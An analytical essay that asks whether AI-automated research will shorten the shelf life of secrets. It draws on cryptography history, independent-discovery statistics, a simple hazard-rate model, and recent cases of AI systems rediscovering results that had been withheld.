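# Will AI-automated research shorten the time that secrets last?

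## What is the shelf life of a secret, and what ends it?

Governments, companies and individual researchers sometimes choose not to publish what they learn. A code-breaking agency might find a way to read a rival's messages, or a laboratory might work out a method that would also help someone build a weapon. Most who withhold a result expect others to find it eventually, and they hope to use the time before then, for instance to replace a weak cipher or stay ahead of a competitor.

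The shelf life of a secret is the time from when its holder learns it until the people the holder is keeping it from learn it, by any route. For example, a cipher's weakness is still secret when two allied governments know it but their adversary does not. Its shelf life ends when the adversary finds the weakness too, even if the adversary also keeps quiet, in which case the public hears nothing and the allies may not find out for years.

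A secret can end through independent rediscovery, where someone else works out the same result without getting it from the holder. A leak is any loss from the holder's own side, whether through gossip, an employee who moves to a rival, accidental disclosure, or theft. Reverse engineering means working backwards from a product the holder has released to how the holder made it. Outsiders can also infer a secret from hints, none of which would give it away alone.

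Trade secret law protects against only some of these routes. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the US Supreme Court explained that the law protects a holder against "improper means", which include theft, wiretapping and even aerial reconnaissance, but not against independent invention, accidental disclosure or reverse engineering. A company with a secret formula can sue someone who stole it, but not a chemist who arrived at the same formula independently.

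People were arguing that the shelf lives of secrets had shortened well before AI systems did research. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, from 2015, argued that secrets which intelligence agencies might once have kept for 25 years or more were coming out much sooner. Many of its examples were leaks and thefts, such as the breach that exposed the personnel records of 22 million US government employees and family members, or contractors who named classified programmes on LinkedIn while job hunting. It also described how secrets could be inferred from small facts. Intelligence agencies have long pieced together such facts about their targets, a practice called the mosaic theory, and by 2015 outsiders could do the same to the agencies. Amateur astronomers, for example, were tracking spy satellites from the ground. We can't use these cases to measure how far the average shelf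 life has fallen, because nobody can list the secrets that held.

AI-automated research, in which AI systems do much of the reading, proposing, experimenting and interpreting, mainly affects rediscovery and inference. It adds seekers (people, groups or AI systems working on the problem that the secret solves) and can shorten each attempt. A system that reads a whole literature can also piece together scattered hints more easily. Automated research has much less effect on whether an engineer gossips or changes jobs. AI can also help thieves break into networks, but a secret's holder can respond with better security, which does nothing to prevent rediscovery.

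To judge any change, one needs to know how long secrets lasted before. Cryptography offers two cases with good dates, and rediscovery ended both.

### Public-key encryption, 1970 to 1977

James Ellis worked for the group inside GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that made codes for the government and the armed forces. In the 1960s the forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of secret keys. Everyone thought it obvious that two parties had to share a secret before they could communicate securely, so nobody had a reason to look for another way, Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. Then he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a phone call should add noise to the line and subtract it at his own end. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the speakers would need no prior secret because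 the recipient takes part in the encryption. Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and in January 1970 he wrote an internal paper proving that, in principle, it could.

GCHQ took almost four more years to find a practical version. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks proposed that the recipient multiply two large prime numbers and send out the product. Anyone can use the product to encipher a message, but deciphering requires the two primes, and finding them from the product is very hard. Malcolm Williamson wrote up a different scheme in January 1974. He later devised a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line, and wrote it up in August 1976.

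By then two American academics were close behind. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976, without a working method. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), Ellis read their work and wrote in a classified paper that July that they had little idea how to get any further. A month later Diffie and Hellman found a method, which was essentially Williamson's key exchange. An NSA official wrote a damage assessment in October, titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret", before they published the method in November. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA cipher, of which Cocks's method is a special case.

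The idea lasted as a secret for about six and a half years, and the factoring cipher for a little under three and a half. The key exchange lasted only three months from Williamson's write-up, though he had thought of it well before. Once the general idea was public, academics took ten months to reach a cipher of Cocks's kind, while GCHQ had taken nearly four years from Ellis's proof. I wouldn't conclude much from a single comparison, but it fits Ellis's own account that the main obstacle had been the belief that there was nothing to find.

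The delay achieved less than one might expect. It did spare the agencies' eavesdroppers some trouble. Bomgardner quotes Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician who worried in 1979 that public-key products would hamper signals intelligence and that the agency's technical advantage would erode. But the agencies were slow to use their head start. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the first military device with public-key cryptography, a secure telephone called the STU-III, dates from the 1980s, and by then academics had been working on the subject openly for years. GCHQ went on hiding its earlier discovery until December 1997, two decades after the technique had stopped being secret. Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

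### Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 to 1990

The other secret was a method of attack. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes part of the message with part of the secret key and passes the result through small lookup tables called S-boxes. An attacker who tries to follow one message through the rounds soon loses track of it, because unknown key bits enter at every table.

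Differential cryptanalysis tracks the difference between two messages as they are enciphered. The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If messages a and b are combined with the same key bits k before entering a table, then (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b, so the difference going into the table doesn't depend on the key. Certain differences going in tend to produce certain differences coming out. An attacker who can get an enormous number of chosen message pairs enciphered will find some whose differences followed a likely path through all the rounds, and can work back from those pairs to the key.

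In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) disclosed that the IBM team he belonged to knew all this by 1974 and had built DES to withstand the attack. One design rule, for example, was that of the 32 input pairs with a given difference, no more than eight could produce the same output difference. The cipher was public from the start, but the team kept the design rules secret after discussions with the NSA, which had advised on the design. The rules would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have weakened the United States' lead over other countries. Coppersmith admits to strong opinions about DES, but anyone can check that the published tables obey the rules he lists.

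Outsiders found the attack through another cipher, FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a four-round version of FEAL using some of the same ideas. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, began their work that year, and in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* they credit FEAL with prompting the first version of their attack. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and a series of papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. The attack in their *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* could break DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their best attack on the full sixteen rounds needed more than 10^14 chosen messages, all encrypted on the victim's machine, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

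Here the delay lasted about sixteen years and achieved much more. When the attack became public, the most widely used civilian cipher was already protected against it, and the United States had kept its lead in the meantime. But the secrecy also led many people to suspect that IBM was hiding a trap door in DES, and it left the designers of FEAL with no published account of the attack to guard against. Researchers also uncovered part of the secret by reverse engineering the cipher, which revealed several of its design rules.

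We know both histories because the holders told them after someone else had published the same result. A withheld result that nobody ever rediscovered would leave no such story. A less selective picture has to come from ordinary science.

### How often do researchers find the same thing?

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Sociologists call such cases multiples and have collected them for a century. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 in 1922, although critics attacked them for being vague about what counted as the same idea, according to Bikard (INSEAD Knowledge). *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) cites two later lists, of 264 and 1,434 multiples. We can't tell from these lists how often multiples occur, because nobody listed the discoveries that only one person made.

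In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy looked for studies of independent discovery with a proper denominator. He found several, including Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974), which surveyed scientists on whether others had "anticipated" (scooped) them; an early draft of Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), on protein structures; a study by Painter and colleagues of new technical words in evolutionary medicine; and a study by Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds of disputes at the US patent office.

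| Study | What it covered | Share with more than one finder |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | 1,947 US scientists, 1966 | 63% scooped at least once in their career; 1.2% already scooped on their current project |
| Hill and Stein | 67,297 protein-structure projects, 1999–2017 | 5% in a late-stage race with another team |
| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new technical words, 2007–2011 | 5.6% introduced by more than one paper in the same year |
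| Ganguli and colleagues | 1,329 patent disputes, against some 6.3 million applications | 0.02% |

These figures measure different things. If Hagstrom's scientists were on average halfway through their projects, the 1.2% rate so far implies about 2.5% over a whole project. Hill and Stein's 5% includes both winners and losers of races, and the chance of losing one is about 3%. The figure for technical words is probably too high, because one author can use a new word in two papers. Clancy estimates 2–3% for academic work and puts the rate for patents much lower.

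He then considers an idea that a researcher has dropped. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54–67%. On those numbers, a randomly chosen secret would last a long time. There is some support for this from the Cold War, when Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

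Withheld results may be rediscovered more often than this. Hill and Stein's 3% covers only the wait between submitting a paper and publishing it, usually two to six months. If that chance stayed constant, it would be 6–17% a year, although teams that start from the same lead may also tend to finish together, which would make the later years safer. Publication also discourages duplicates, since most people stop working on a problem once they read the answer, whereas people looking for a withheld result carry on. Clancy cites a study by Lück and colleagues, which found that when the US patent office began to disclose applications earlier, the number of later applications that collided with pending ones fell by 5–15%, so secrecy does cause some extra rediscovery, but not a great deal.

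Importance makes a larger difference. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, estimated the promise of each protein structure from facts that scientists could know before they began, such as how many papers already existed on the protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of promise were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists can see which problems will bring acclaim, so more of them work on those problems, and two are more likely to succeed at about the same time. Clancy estimates that if an important result has a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance that it stays unfound for twenty years drops to 12%.

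Research on breakthroughs supports the same conclusion, though with weaker methods. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced the earlier work they built on, and counted papers as multiples if they displaced the same predecessor. A few problems attracted far more finders than chance alone would produce. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same result, and someone who needs a particular secret needs that result. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that 34 of 80 candidate papers checked were independent simultaneous discoveries. Because these papers were already candidates, that share can't be generalized to science as a whole.

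Whether a lost idea is rediscovered depends on whether people can see its importance in advance. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of staying lost are those that turn out to matter but did not look promising beforehand, because few people pursue them. Non-secret encryption was such an idea in the 1960s, when it looked impossible. Holders can see the value of most results they withhold, and rivals often can too, so the figures for important work are probably the better guide to withheld results.

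People who hold a secret are poor judges of how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists for the chance of being scooped between submission and publication, and the average answer was 27%, nine times the real figure. Ellis made the opposite mistake in July 1976, when he gave Diffie and Hellman little chance of succeeding, a month before they did. Worry about being scooped has grown. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compared surveys of mathematicians, physicists and experimental biologists from 1966 and 1998. The share at least slightly concerned about being scooped rose from 64% to 74%, and the share who did not feel safe discussing current work with everyone in their field rose from 49% to 72%.

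### What an AI research agent does

All these figures describe human seekers. An AI research agent is a language model with tools, such as literature search and computers for running programs, and software that lets it take successive steps without a person prompting each one.

Suppose someone asks such an agent whether a new cipher has a weakness. The agent searches for published attacks on similar ciphers and reads them. It proposes a few lines of attack, picks one, and writes a program to try it on a version of the cipher with fewer rounds, much as human cryptanalysts do. If the program fails, as it often does at first, the agent reads the error message and corrects the code. It then compares the results with what it expected and either extends the attack to more rounds or tries another idea. At the end it writes a report. A person may only choose the question and check the answer, or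 may step in at every stage. Several agents can pursue different ideas at once.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides research on AI into similar tasks: studying other work, creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results and communicating them. The report draws on a workshop held in July 2025, when AI systems helped most with engineering, especially writing code. One machine learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another participant had used AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models. These are anecdotes, and the report also mentions a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The participants disagreed on whether progress would accelerate or level off.

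By December 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and doing a growing share of the research. They often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An AI agent can go through the whole research cycle alone when the experiment is a computation, as with ciphers, software and much of AI. Laboratory bench experiments still need someone to do the physical work, which often takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

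An agent like this is a new kind of seeker, and its owners can copy it. The question is whether AI-automated research speeds up independent rediscovery, by how much, and for which kinds of secret.

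## How would automated research change the rate of rediscovery?

A simple model helps show how long a result would stay secret if more researchers were looking for it and they worked faster. Its rates are invented for illustration because nobody has measured them for withheld results.

### A model of shelf life

Suppose N seekers are working on the problem and each finds the result at a rate of r per year. N includes only seekers whose success would end the secret, meaning the people the holder is hiding it from and anyone who would publish it or tell them. Leaks happen at a rate of L per year.

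In a very short time dt, the chance that the secret ends is (Nr + L)dt, since tiny separate chances simply add up. The chance that it lasts is 1 − (Nr + L)dt. To last for a longer time t it has to get through every one of these short intervals, and multiplying the chances together gives:

chance of lasting until time t = exp(−(Nr + L)t)

expected shelf life = 1/(Nr + L)

A rate of 100% a year means one event a year on average, so a secret facing that rate still has a 37% chance of lasting a year.

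If five research groups each find a secret result at a rate of 2% a year, their combined rate is 10%, which is also Clancy's rough figure for an important academic result. If leaks add another 10%, the total is 20% a year and the secret lasts 5 years on average. If AI then makes each group five times as fast and doubles the number of groups, the ten groups have a combined rate of 100% a year. With leaks still adding 10%, the average falls to about 11 months.

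The same change has much less effect on a secret that was already leaking quickly. At a leak rate of 100% a year, the secret lasts 11 months before AI arrives and 6 months afterwards.

| | Seekers | Rate for each | Leak rate | Expected shelf life | Chance of lasting two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few leaks, before AI | 5 | 2% | 10% | 5 years | 67% |
| Few leaks, with AI | 10 | 10% | 10% | 11 months | 11% |
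| Many leaks, before AI | 5 | 2% | 100% | 11 months | 11% |
| Many leaks, with AI | 10 | 10% | 100% | 6 months | 2% |

So faster rediscovery shortens shelf life most for the holders who guard their secrets best. It also makes guarding them less worthwhile. Stopping every leak would double the shelf life from 5 years to 10 in the first row, but would add only about a month in the second.

More seekers and faster seekers have the same effect in the formula, but they have different causes. The number of human seekers depends on how many people have the training, while the number of AI seekers depends more on how many people care about the question and can pay for an attempt. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, which it said cost under $2,000 each. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out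 that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If nine attempts failed for each one that worked, the real price of a solution was closer to $20,000, and r is much lower than the ten successes suggest. Blind rediscovery tests, in which an AI system tries to find a known result that it has not seen, estimate r more directly.

Real seekers also vary widely in their rates of rediscovery, and the total rate is the sum of these. A single laboratory with a rate of 50% a year therefore adds more to the total than twenty groups at 2% each. A holder who counts rivals without asking how fast the best of them works could badly misjudge how long the secret will last.

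### Slow stages

In the model, a seeker can succeed on the first day, which is unrealistic for anything that takes years to build. Suppose that working out a secret from scratch takes 8 years: 2 to find the idea, 1 for computation, and 5 to build and test equipment. If AI speeds up the first two stages tenfold, they take 0.2 and 0.1 years, and the total falls to 5.3 years. A hundredfold speed-up would reduce it only to 5.03. Speeding up part of a job can't save more time than that part took, a limit computer designers call Amdahl's law.

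Without the physical stage, the same tenfold speed-up cuts 3 years to 0.3, or a little under four months.

Adding more teams doesn't remove the limit either. Ten teams looking for an idea will probably find it sooner than one team, because the luckiest of them finds it first. But if they need equipment that takes five years to build, each team still needs about five years.

How much of this delay protects a secret depends on what the secret is. Public-key encryption was pencil-and-paper work from James Ellis's proof to Clifford Cocks's cipher, so an AI agent could now attempt every stage of it. A cipher's weakness stops being secret once an adversary has found the attack and checked it on a computer. If the secret is how to make a machine or a material work, a rival who has only the idea may still lack most of the secret. The years the rival spends building it then add to the time the secret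 lasts, which matters most for weapons.

The five years could shrink, though, if an AI system found a design that needs less building or replaced some of the tests with simulations. But some non-physical stages are also slow, such as waiting for a permit or for time on a scarce instrument. And when an idea can only be tested by a slow experiment, finding the right idea is slow too, even if an agent can propose new ones quickly.

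### Two teams, one AI model

The formula also treats the seekers' successes as independent, because it adds their rates together. An episode in July 2026 gives good reason to doubt that they are.

It concerned unclonable encryption, a branch of quantum cryptography. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so a message stored in quantum particles might resist copying in a way that ordinary data can't. Researchers test a scheme by imagining an attacker who intercepts one encrypted bit before the key is public. The attacker splits what he has between two accomplices, Bob and Charlie, who cannot talk to each other. Both then learn the key, and the attack succeeds if both correctly name the bit. An attacker can succeed half the time against any scheme by passing everything to Bob, who decrypts it, while Charlie guesses. Researchers want a scheme in which no attack does noticeably better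 than that.

Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern form of the problem in 2019. By 2026 researchers had several partial solutions, but some were too slow to run, others needed special assumptions, and one efficient scheme gave only weak security.

That July, a speaker at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley raised the problem again. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, the listeners included Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years earlier and was surprised to hear that it was still open. He gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI system that runs four AI agents in parallel by default. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, a professor at UC Santa Barbara, gave it to the same system, and neither team knew about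 the other. OpenAI had just released the underlying model, whose *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July.

The teams worked quite differently. Ragavan supervised his agents closely, letting them run for two hours at a time, then checking their work and redirecting them when necessary. *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026) describes how he first asked them to try many approaches, and they settled on one promising scheme. In the early rounds they could show only that an attack's success rate stayed below a constant greater than one half, and they lowered that constant slowly. He then pushed them towards a simpler kind of argument, which limits how far certain matrices can stretch a vector. They found a complete proof in the sixth round.

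In *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026), Ananth and Sahai credit an AI model with the whole construction and the main ideas of the proof. They used a harness, which is software that organises the work of AI models. Their harness drew on one built at UCLA to make models propose solutions and criticise them, and on a prompt that OpenAI had published with its proof of a different conjecture.

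They submitted their paper on 23 July at 10:35 a.m. California time. Ragavan submitted his three hours and eighteen minutes later. The same day, he sent a draft to a friend, Yao-Ting Lin, one of Ananth's doctoral students. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, Lin heard about the other proof in a meeting and put the two teams in touch. The teams later merged their papers.

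The results were nearly the same. In both schemes, the key picks one measurement out of an enormous set, and the sender prepares n quantum bits so that this measurement reveals the message. An attacker has to split the quantum bits before he knows which measurement the key picks. With 20 quantum bits, Ragavan's proof limits any attack to a success rate of about 50.05%, and the other team's original proof limits it to about 50.07%. Ragavan called the constructions and proofs "essentially identical" and noted only one real difference, in how they proved an intermediate step.

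Just before posting the scheme, Ananth remembered having seen something like it. Broadbent and several colleagues had published a close relative earlier that year. Their version used a much smaller set of measurements, and they had only conjectured how secure it was. Broadbent told Scientific American that in hindsight it was an obvious thing to look into.

A third team had been studying the same family of schemes since May. *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, 2026) proves only partial security, and the team used older models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, for some of the work. The newer model may explain the difference, but this team also did more of the work by hand and was pursuing other questions about the schemes, so the comparison is loose.

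Ragavan made the rediscovery independently, in that he took nothing from Ananth and Sahai, but the two successes were far from statistically independent. Both teams got the same question from the same place, and both had the same new model and the same literature, which already contained a nearly finished answer. The things they did differently hardly affected the outcome. Ananth had expected something like this because "everybody has access" to the model.

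This kind of overlap changes what a holder should expect. Take the ten AI-assisted groups from the example above, with a combined rate of 100% a year, and leave leaks aside. If the groups are independent, the secret has a 37% chance of lasting one year and a 5% chance of lasting three. Now suppose all ten use the same AI model, and there is an even chance that the model cannot solve the problem at all. If it can, they find the answer at a combined rate of 200%. The average rate at the start is the same as before, but the secret now has a 57% chance of lasting one year and a 50% chance of lasting three:

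½ + ½ exp(−2t)

In practice no company would wait three years to release a better model, and all ten groups could try again within days of the release. A secret might therefore be safe for as long as the current models can't find it, and then be found by several groups soon after a new release. A year without rediscovery would be little evidence that the next year will be safe. Ten groups using the same model also count as fewer than ten independent seekers, while a single group with a different model or an unusual idea may add more to the chance of rediscovery than its size suggests.

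### What a rumour can do

The audience at the Berkeley talk learned only that a problem was open. News that someone has solved a problem can have a stronger effect.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which carry a million-dollar prize each, had been solved. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company then set a new internal model to work on the remaining problems. About 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars, produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Willison that the computer-checked proof was finished on 6 September.

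OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster posted the night before OpenAI's announcement that the two of them had proved a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which mathematicians widely saw as a step towards Navier–Stokes.

According to OpenAI, the rumour changed how much it spent and what it spent it on. Within a few days, it went from not having its model work on the problem to having thousands of agents work on it. In the formula, both N and r can jump when a seeker learns that an answer probably exists. This fits Ellis's explanation that nobody had looked for public-key encryption because everyone thought it was impossible. A holder who reveals only that a result exists may still greatly shorten the time it stays secret.

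The episode also shows that rediscovery can be hard to distinguish from a leak. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It said a connection through de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely, but that it could not rule one out. People who do secret research with a company's AI model may be passing hints to that company, and this risk belongs in L.

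### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Seekers with different AI models can also find the same result at about the same time, or at least appear to. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later, according to the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

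Valiant's conjecture compares the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. In a two-by-two grid with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids both are sums of a huge number of products. The determinant has a shortcut in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the grid's width n. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

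Both companies proved him right, with slightly different bounds. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports the bounds as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations for Anthropic and exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) for OpenAI, where Ω means "at least some constant times". For large enough grids, both exceed any fixed power of n, since such a power can be written as exp(c log n) for a constant c.

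On a first reading, Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. Both proofs compress a computation in some way and finish with diagonalization, an old method that builds an object to differ from every item on a list. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme that mathematicians had developed with this problem in mind. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, describes Anthropic's argument as using almost no algebraic geometry. Zhang's article (cited above for the timing) adds that the two proofs differ at some key steps. So two companies' models seem to have used related approaches that differ from the one specialists had developed. This may be because the models learned from much the same literature or because the problem has only one short solution, but the two proofs alone can't settle which.

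The four-hour gap is even harder to interpret, because a company chooses when to release a result. On 6 October OpenAI published 372 mathematical results at once, on the advice of a group of distinguished mathematicians. Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, links to one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, in a file with 23 September in its name. Going by that date, the paper existed almost two weeks before its release, and the model may have found the proof even earlier.

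Rivals also react to each other. A company with an unpublished proof has a strong reason to release it within hours of a competitor's, to claim a share of the credit and to show that it didn't copy. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced on the same day, 26 October, that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. If two companies picked release dates at random within the same month, the dates would match about one time in thirty. Two matches in two months look more like reaction or agreement than chance, although some coincidences are likely with so many results coming out. Agreement is possible, since OpenAI says it offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a joint announcement in September.

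We can't infer from the four-hour gap how long the proof would have stayed secret if Anthropic had withheld it. We know only that both companies had a proof by the end of 23 November. OpenAI might have had its own for weeks, in which case Anthropic would have had no secret to keep from it. Or OpenAI might have started only after hearing a rumour, and without the rumour it might have taken months. Dated logs of the agents' work would be much better evidence than the dates of papers.

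The dates for unclonable encryption are more certain. Both teams began after a talk in July and submitted on July 23, so they found their proofs at most about three weeks apart. Ragavan estimated that the whole effort took about two weeks, from first idea to finished paper.

Unreleased results don't appear in such comparisons. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 27 November that he knew of a major theoretical result in code-breaking that AI laboratories would soon publish. At least one laboratory had presumably found it by then, but an outsider counting publications would have missed it.

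### Calendar time and progress

A twelve-month lead means that rivals, at their present pace, need twelve months to reach the holder's current position. If the whole field becomes five times as fast, they get there in 2.4 months. The holder also moves five times as fast, so the gap between what each side can do stays the same.

Whether the shorter lead matters depends on what the holder wanted it for. A company that only wants a better product than its competitor may be no worse off. If the holder needs the time to protect people, the question is whether the protection speeds up as well. Suppose every rate in the model rises by a factor of k and the defence time, the time defenders need to make the result harmless, shrinks by the same factor. The chance that the secret outlasts the defence is then exactly what it was:

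exp(−k(Nr + L) × t/k) = exp(−(Nr + L)t)

Defences rarely speed up so evenly. Suppose that defenders need 3 years in the example of the secret with few leaks, whose total rate rose from 20% to 110% a year. Before AI, the secret had a 55% chance of lasting that long. If one of the three years is desk work and the other two go on replacing equipment, a tenfold speed-up of the desk work cuts the defence time to 2.1 years, and the secret has only a 10% chance of lasting long enough. If all three years were desk work, the defence would take 0.3 years and the secret would have a 72% chance of lasting long enough. That is better than before AI because, in this example, the defenders became ten times as fast while the total rate, which includes leaks, grew only five and a half times.

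Clancy's rediscovery rate of 10% a year for an important result describes a year of mostly human work. If agents now do five years' worth of that work in one year, the chance of rediscovery builds up five times as fast. On those assumptions, an important result that nobody leaks would have a 61% chance of going a year without being rediscovered, down from 90%.

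## Can AI systems find a result that has been withheld from them?

Several research teams have tested this by blind rediscovery, in which the tester acts as the secret's holder, withholding a result and asking an AI system to find it. Outcomes so far range from an exact match to almost nothing, partly because the teams used different models and partly because some revealed far more than others when asking the question.

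### An unpublished answer about bacteria

In 2025 Google asked José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, to try its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose, debate and refine hypotheses. Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that he chose a question his team had already answered in the laboratory. The team had not yet published the answer.

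The question was how certain mobile pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread from one species of bacteria to another. They travel rather like phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. Each kind of tail fits only some bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid but has to get its tail from a phage. Penadés's team had found that a cf-PICI can use tails from many phages, which lets it enter many different bacteria.

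Penadés's team had spent ten years on the problem, and Google's AI co-scientist gave the same answer two days after receiving a short prompt, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. The team assessed the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, and the correct one ranked first. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his data. Google said it did not, according to the technology site BGR.

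The co-scientist already had much of the answer, though, in a paper the team published in 2023 on how these elements take phage tails. At the time, the biologists thought an element could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The co-scientist may have reached the rest of the answer because it overlooked the same-cell restriction, which the biologists had taken for granted. Penadés agrees that everything was already published "in different bits" and credits the system with putting them together.

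This is a fair objection to calling the result creative, but it shouldn't reassure anyone with a secret to keep. Rivals can read published papers too, and the biologists had the same information for years without seeing how it fitted together. The objection does apply to secrets in one respect, because someone had given the system the 2023 paper, whereas a rival would first have to know that it mattered.

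The comparison of two days with ten years is also misleading, because the ten years included the experiments that confirmed the answer. A rival without Penadés's data would still have had to test a list of plausible hypotheses. Testing the top hypothesis first would have worked here, but a single case can't show how often the ranking is right.

More people can now try this. In May 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) published its research on the system in *Nature* and announced a tool that gives individual researchers access to it.

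### The same data and the same conclusion

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, starts from a dataset and a broad objective. For up to 12 hours, it uses agents to analyse the data and search the literature, pools what they find and decides what to look into next. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe seven of its discoveries in the paper *Kosmos*. Three reproduce findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos did not open during the run.

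One of the three came from an experiment on mice. Researchers had activated neurons that lower body temperature and found that the cold protected the animals' brains from injury. To learn why, they measured small molecules in the brains of cooled mice, mice kept warm and untreated mice. Kosmos received these measurements before the researchers had published anything, and was asked to find metabolic changes that could explain the protection. It concluded that the cold brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which takes less energy than making new ones. The researchers had reached the same conclusion.

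Nine of the top fifteen molecules in Kosmos's analysis were also in the researchers' own list, and the sizes of the changes matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit). A close fit is partly to be expected, because Kosmos and the researchers calculated the changes from the same measurements. The matching explanation is stronger evidence that Kosmos can find a withheld result, because it had to choose that explanation from many possible ones. In another of the three runs, Kosmos used sensor readings from solar cell manufacturing to work out how heat and humidity affect the cells' efficiency.

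Kosmos's language models may have been trained on a finding even if Kosmos did not open it during the run. Mitchener and colleagues rule this out for two of the three findings, because each was either unpublished or came out after the models' training data ended. They don't rule it out for the third, which was already published.

Kosmos is strong evidence that withholding a conclusion does little to protect it once the data are public. It is much weaker evidence about cases where the holder withholds the data too. Academic groups who worked with Kosmos estimated that they would have needed about six months to produce the findings from one full run, but a rival would also have to find out which of those findings were true. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. They could confirm 85.5% of the statements about data and 82.1% of those about the literature, but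 only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. The explanation of the cold brains was this kind of interpretation.

### Findings from published papers

A success rate can't be calculated from a few successes picked out by the people who built the system. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is more systematic. It turns 30 papers on the behaviour of language models, from leading conferences in 2024 and 2025, into tasks. An agent gets the research question, the datasets and the measure to use, but not the design of the experiment or the conclusion. One task is to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where in a long input the relevant information sits. The published answer is that models do best when the information is near the beginning or the end.

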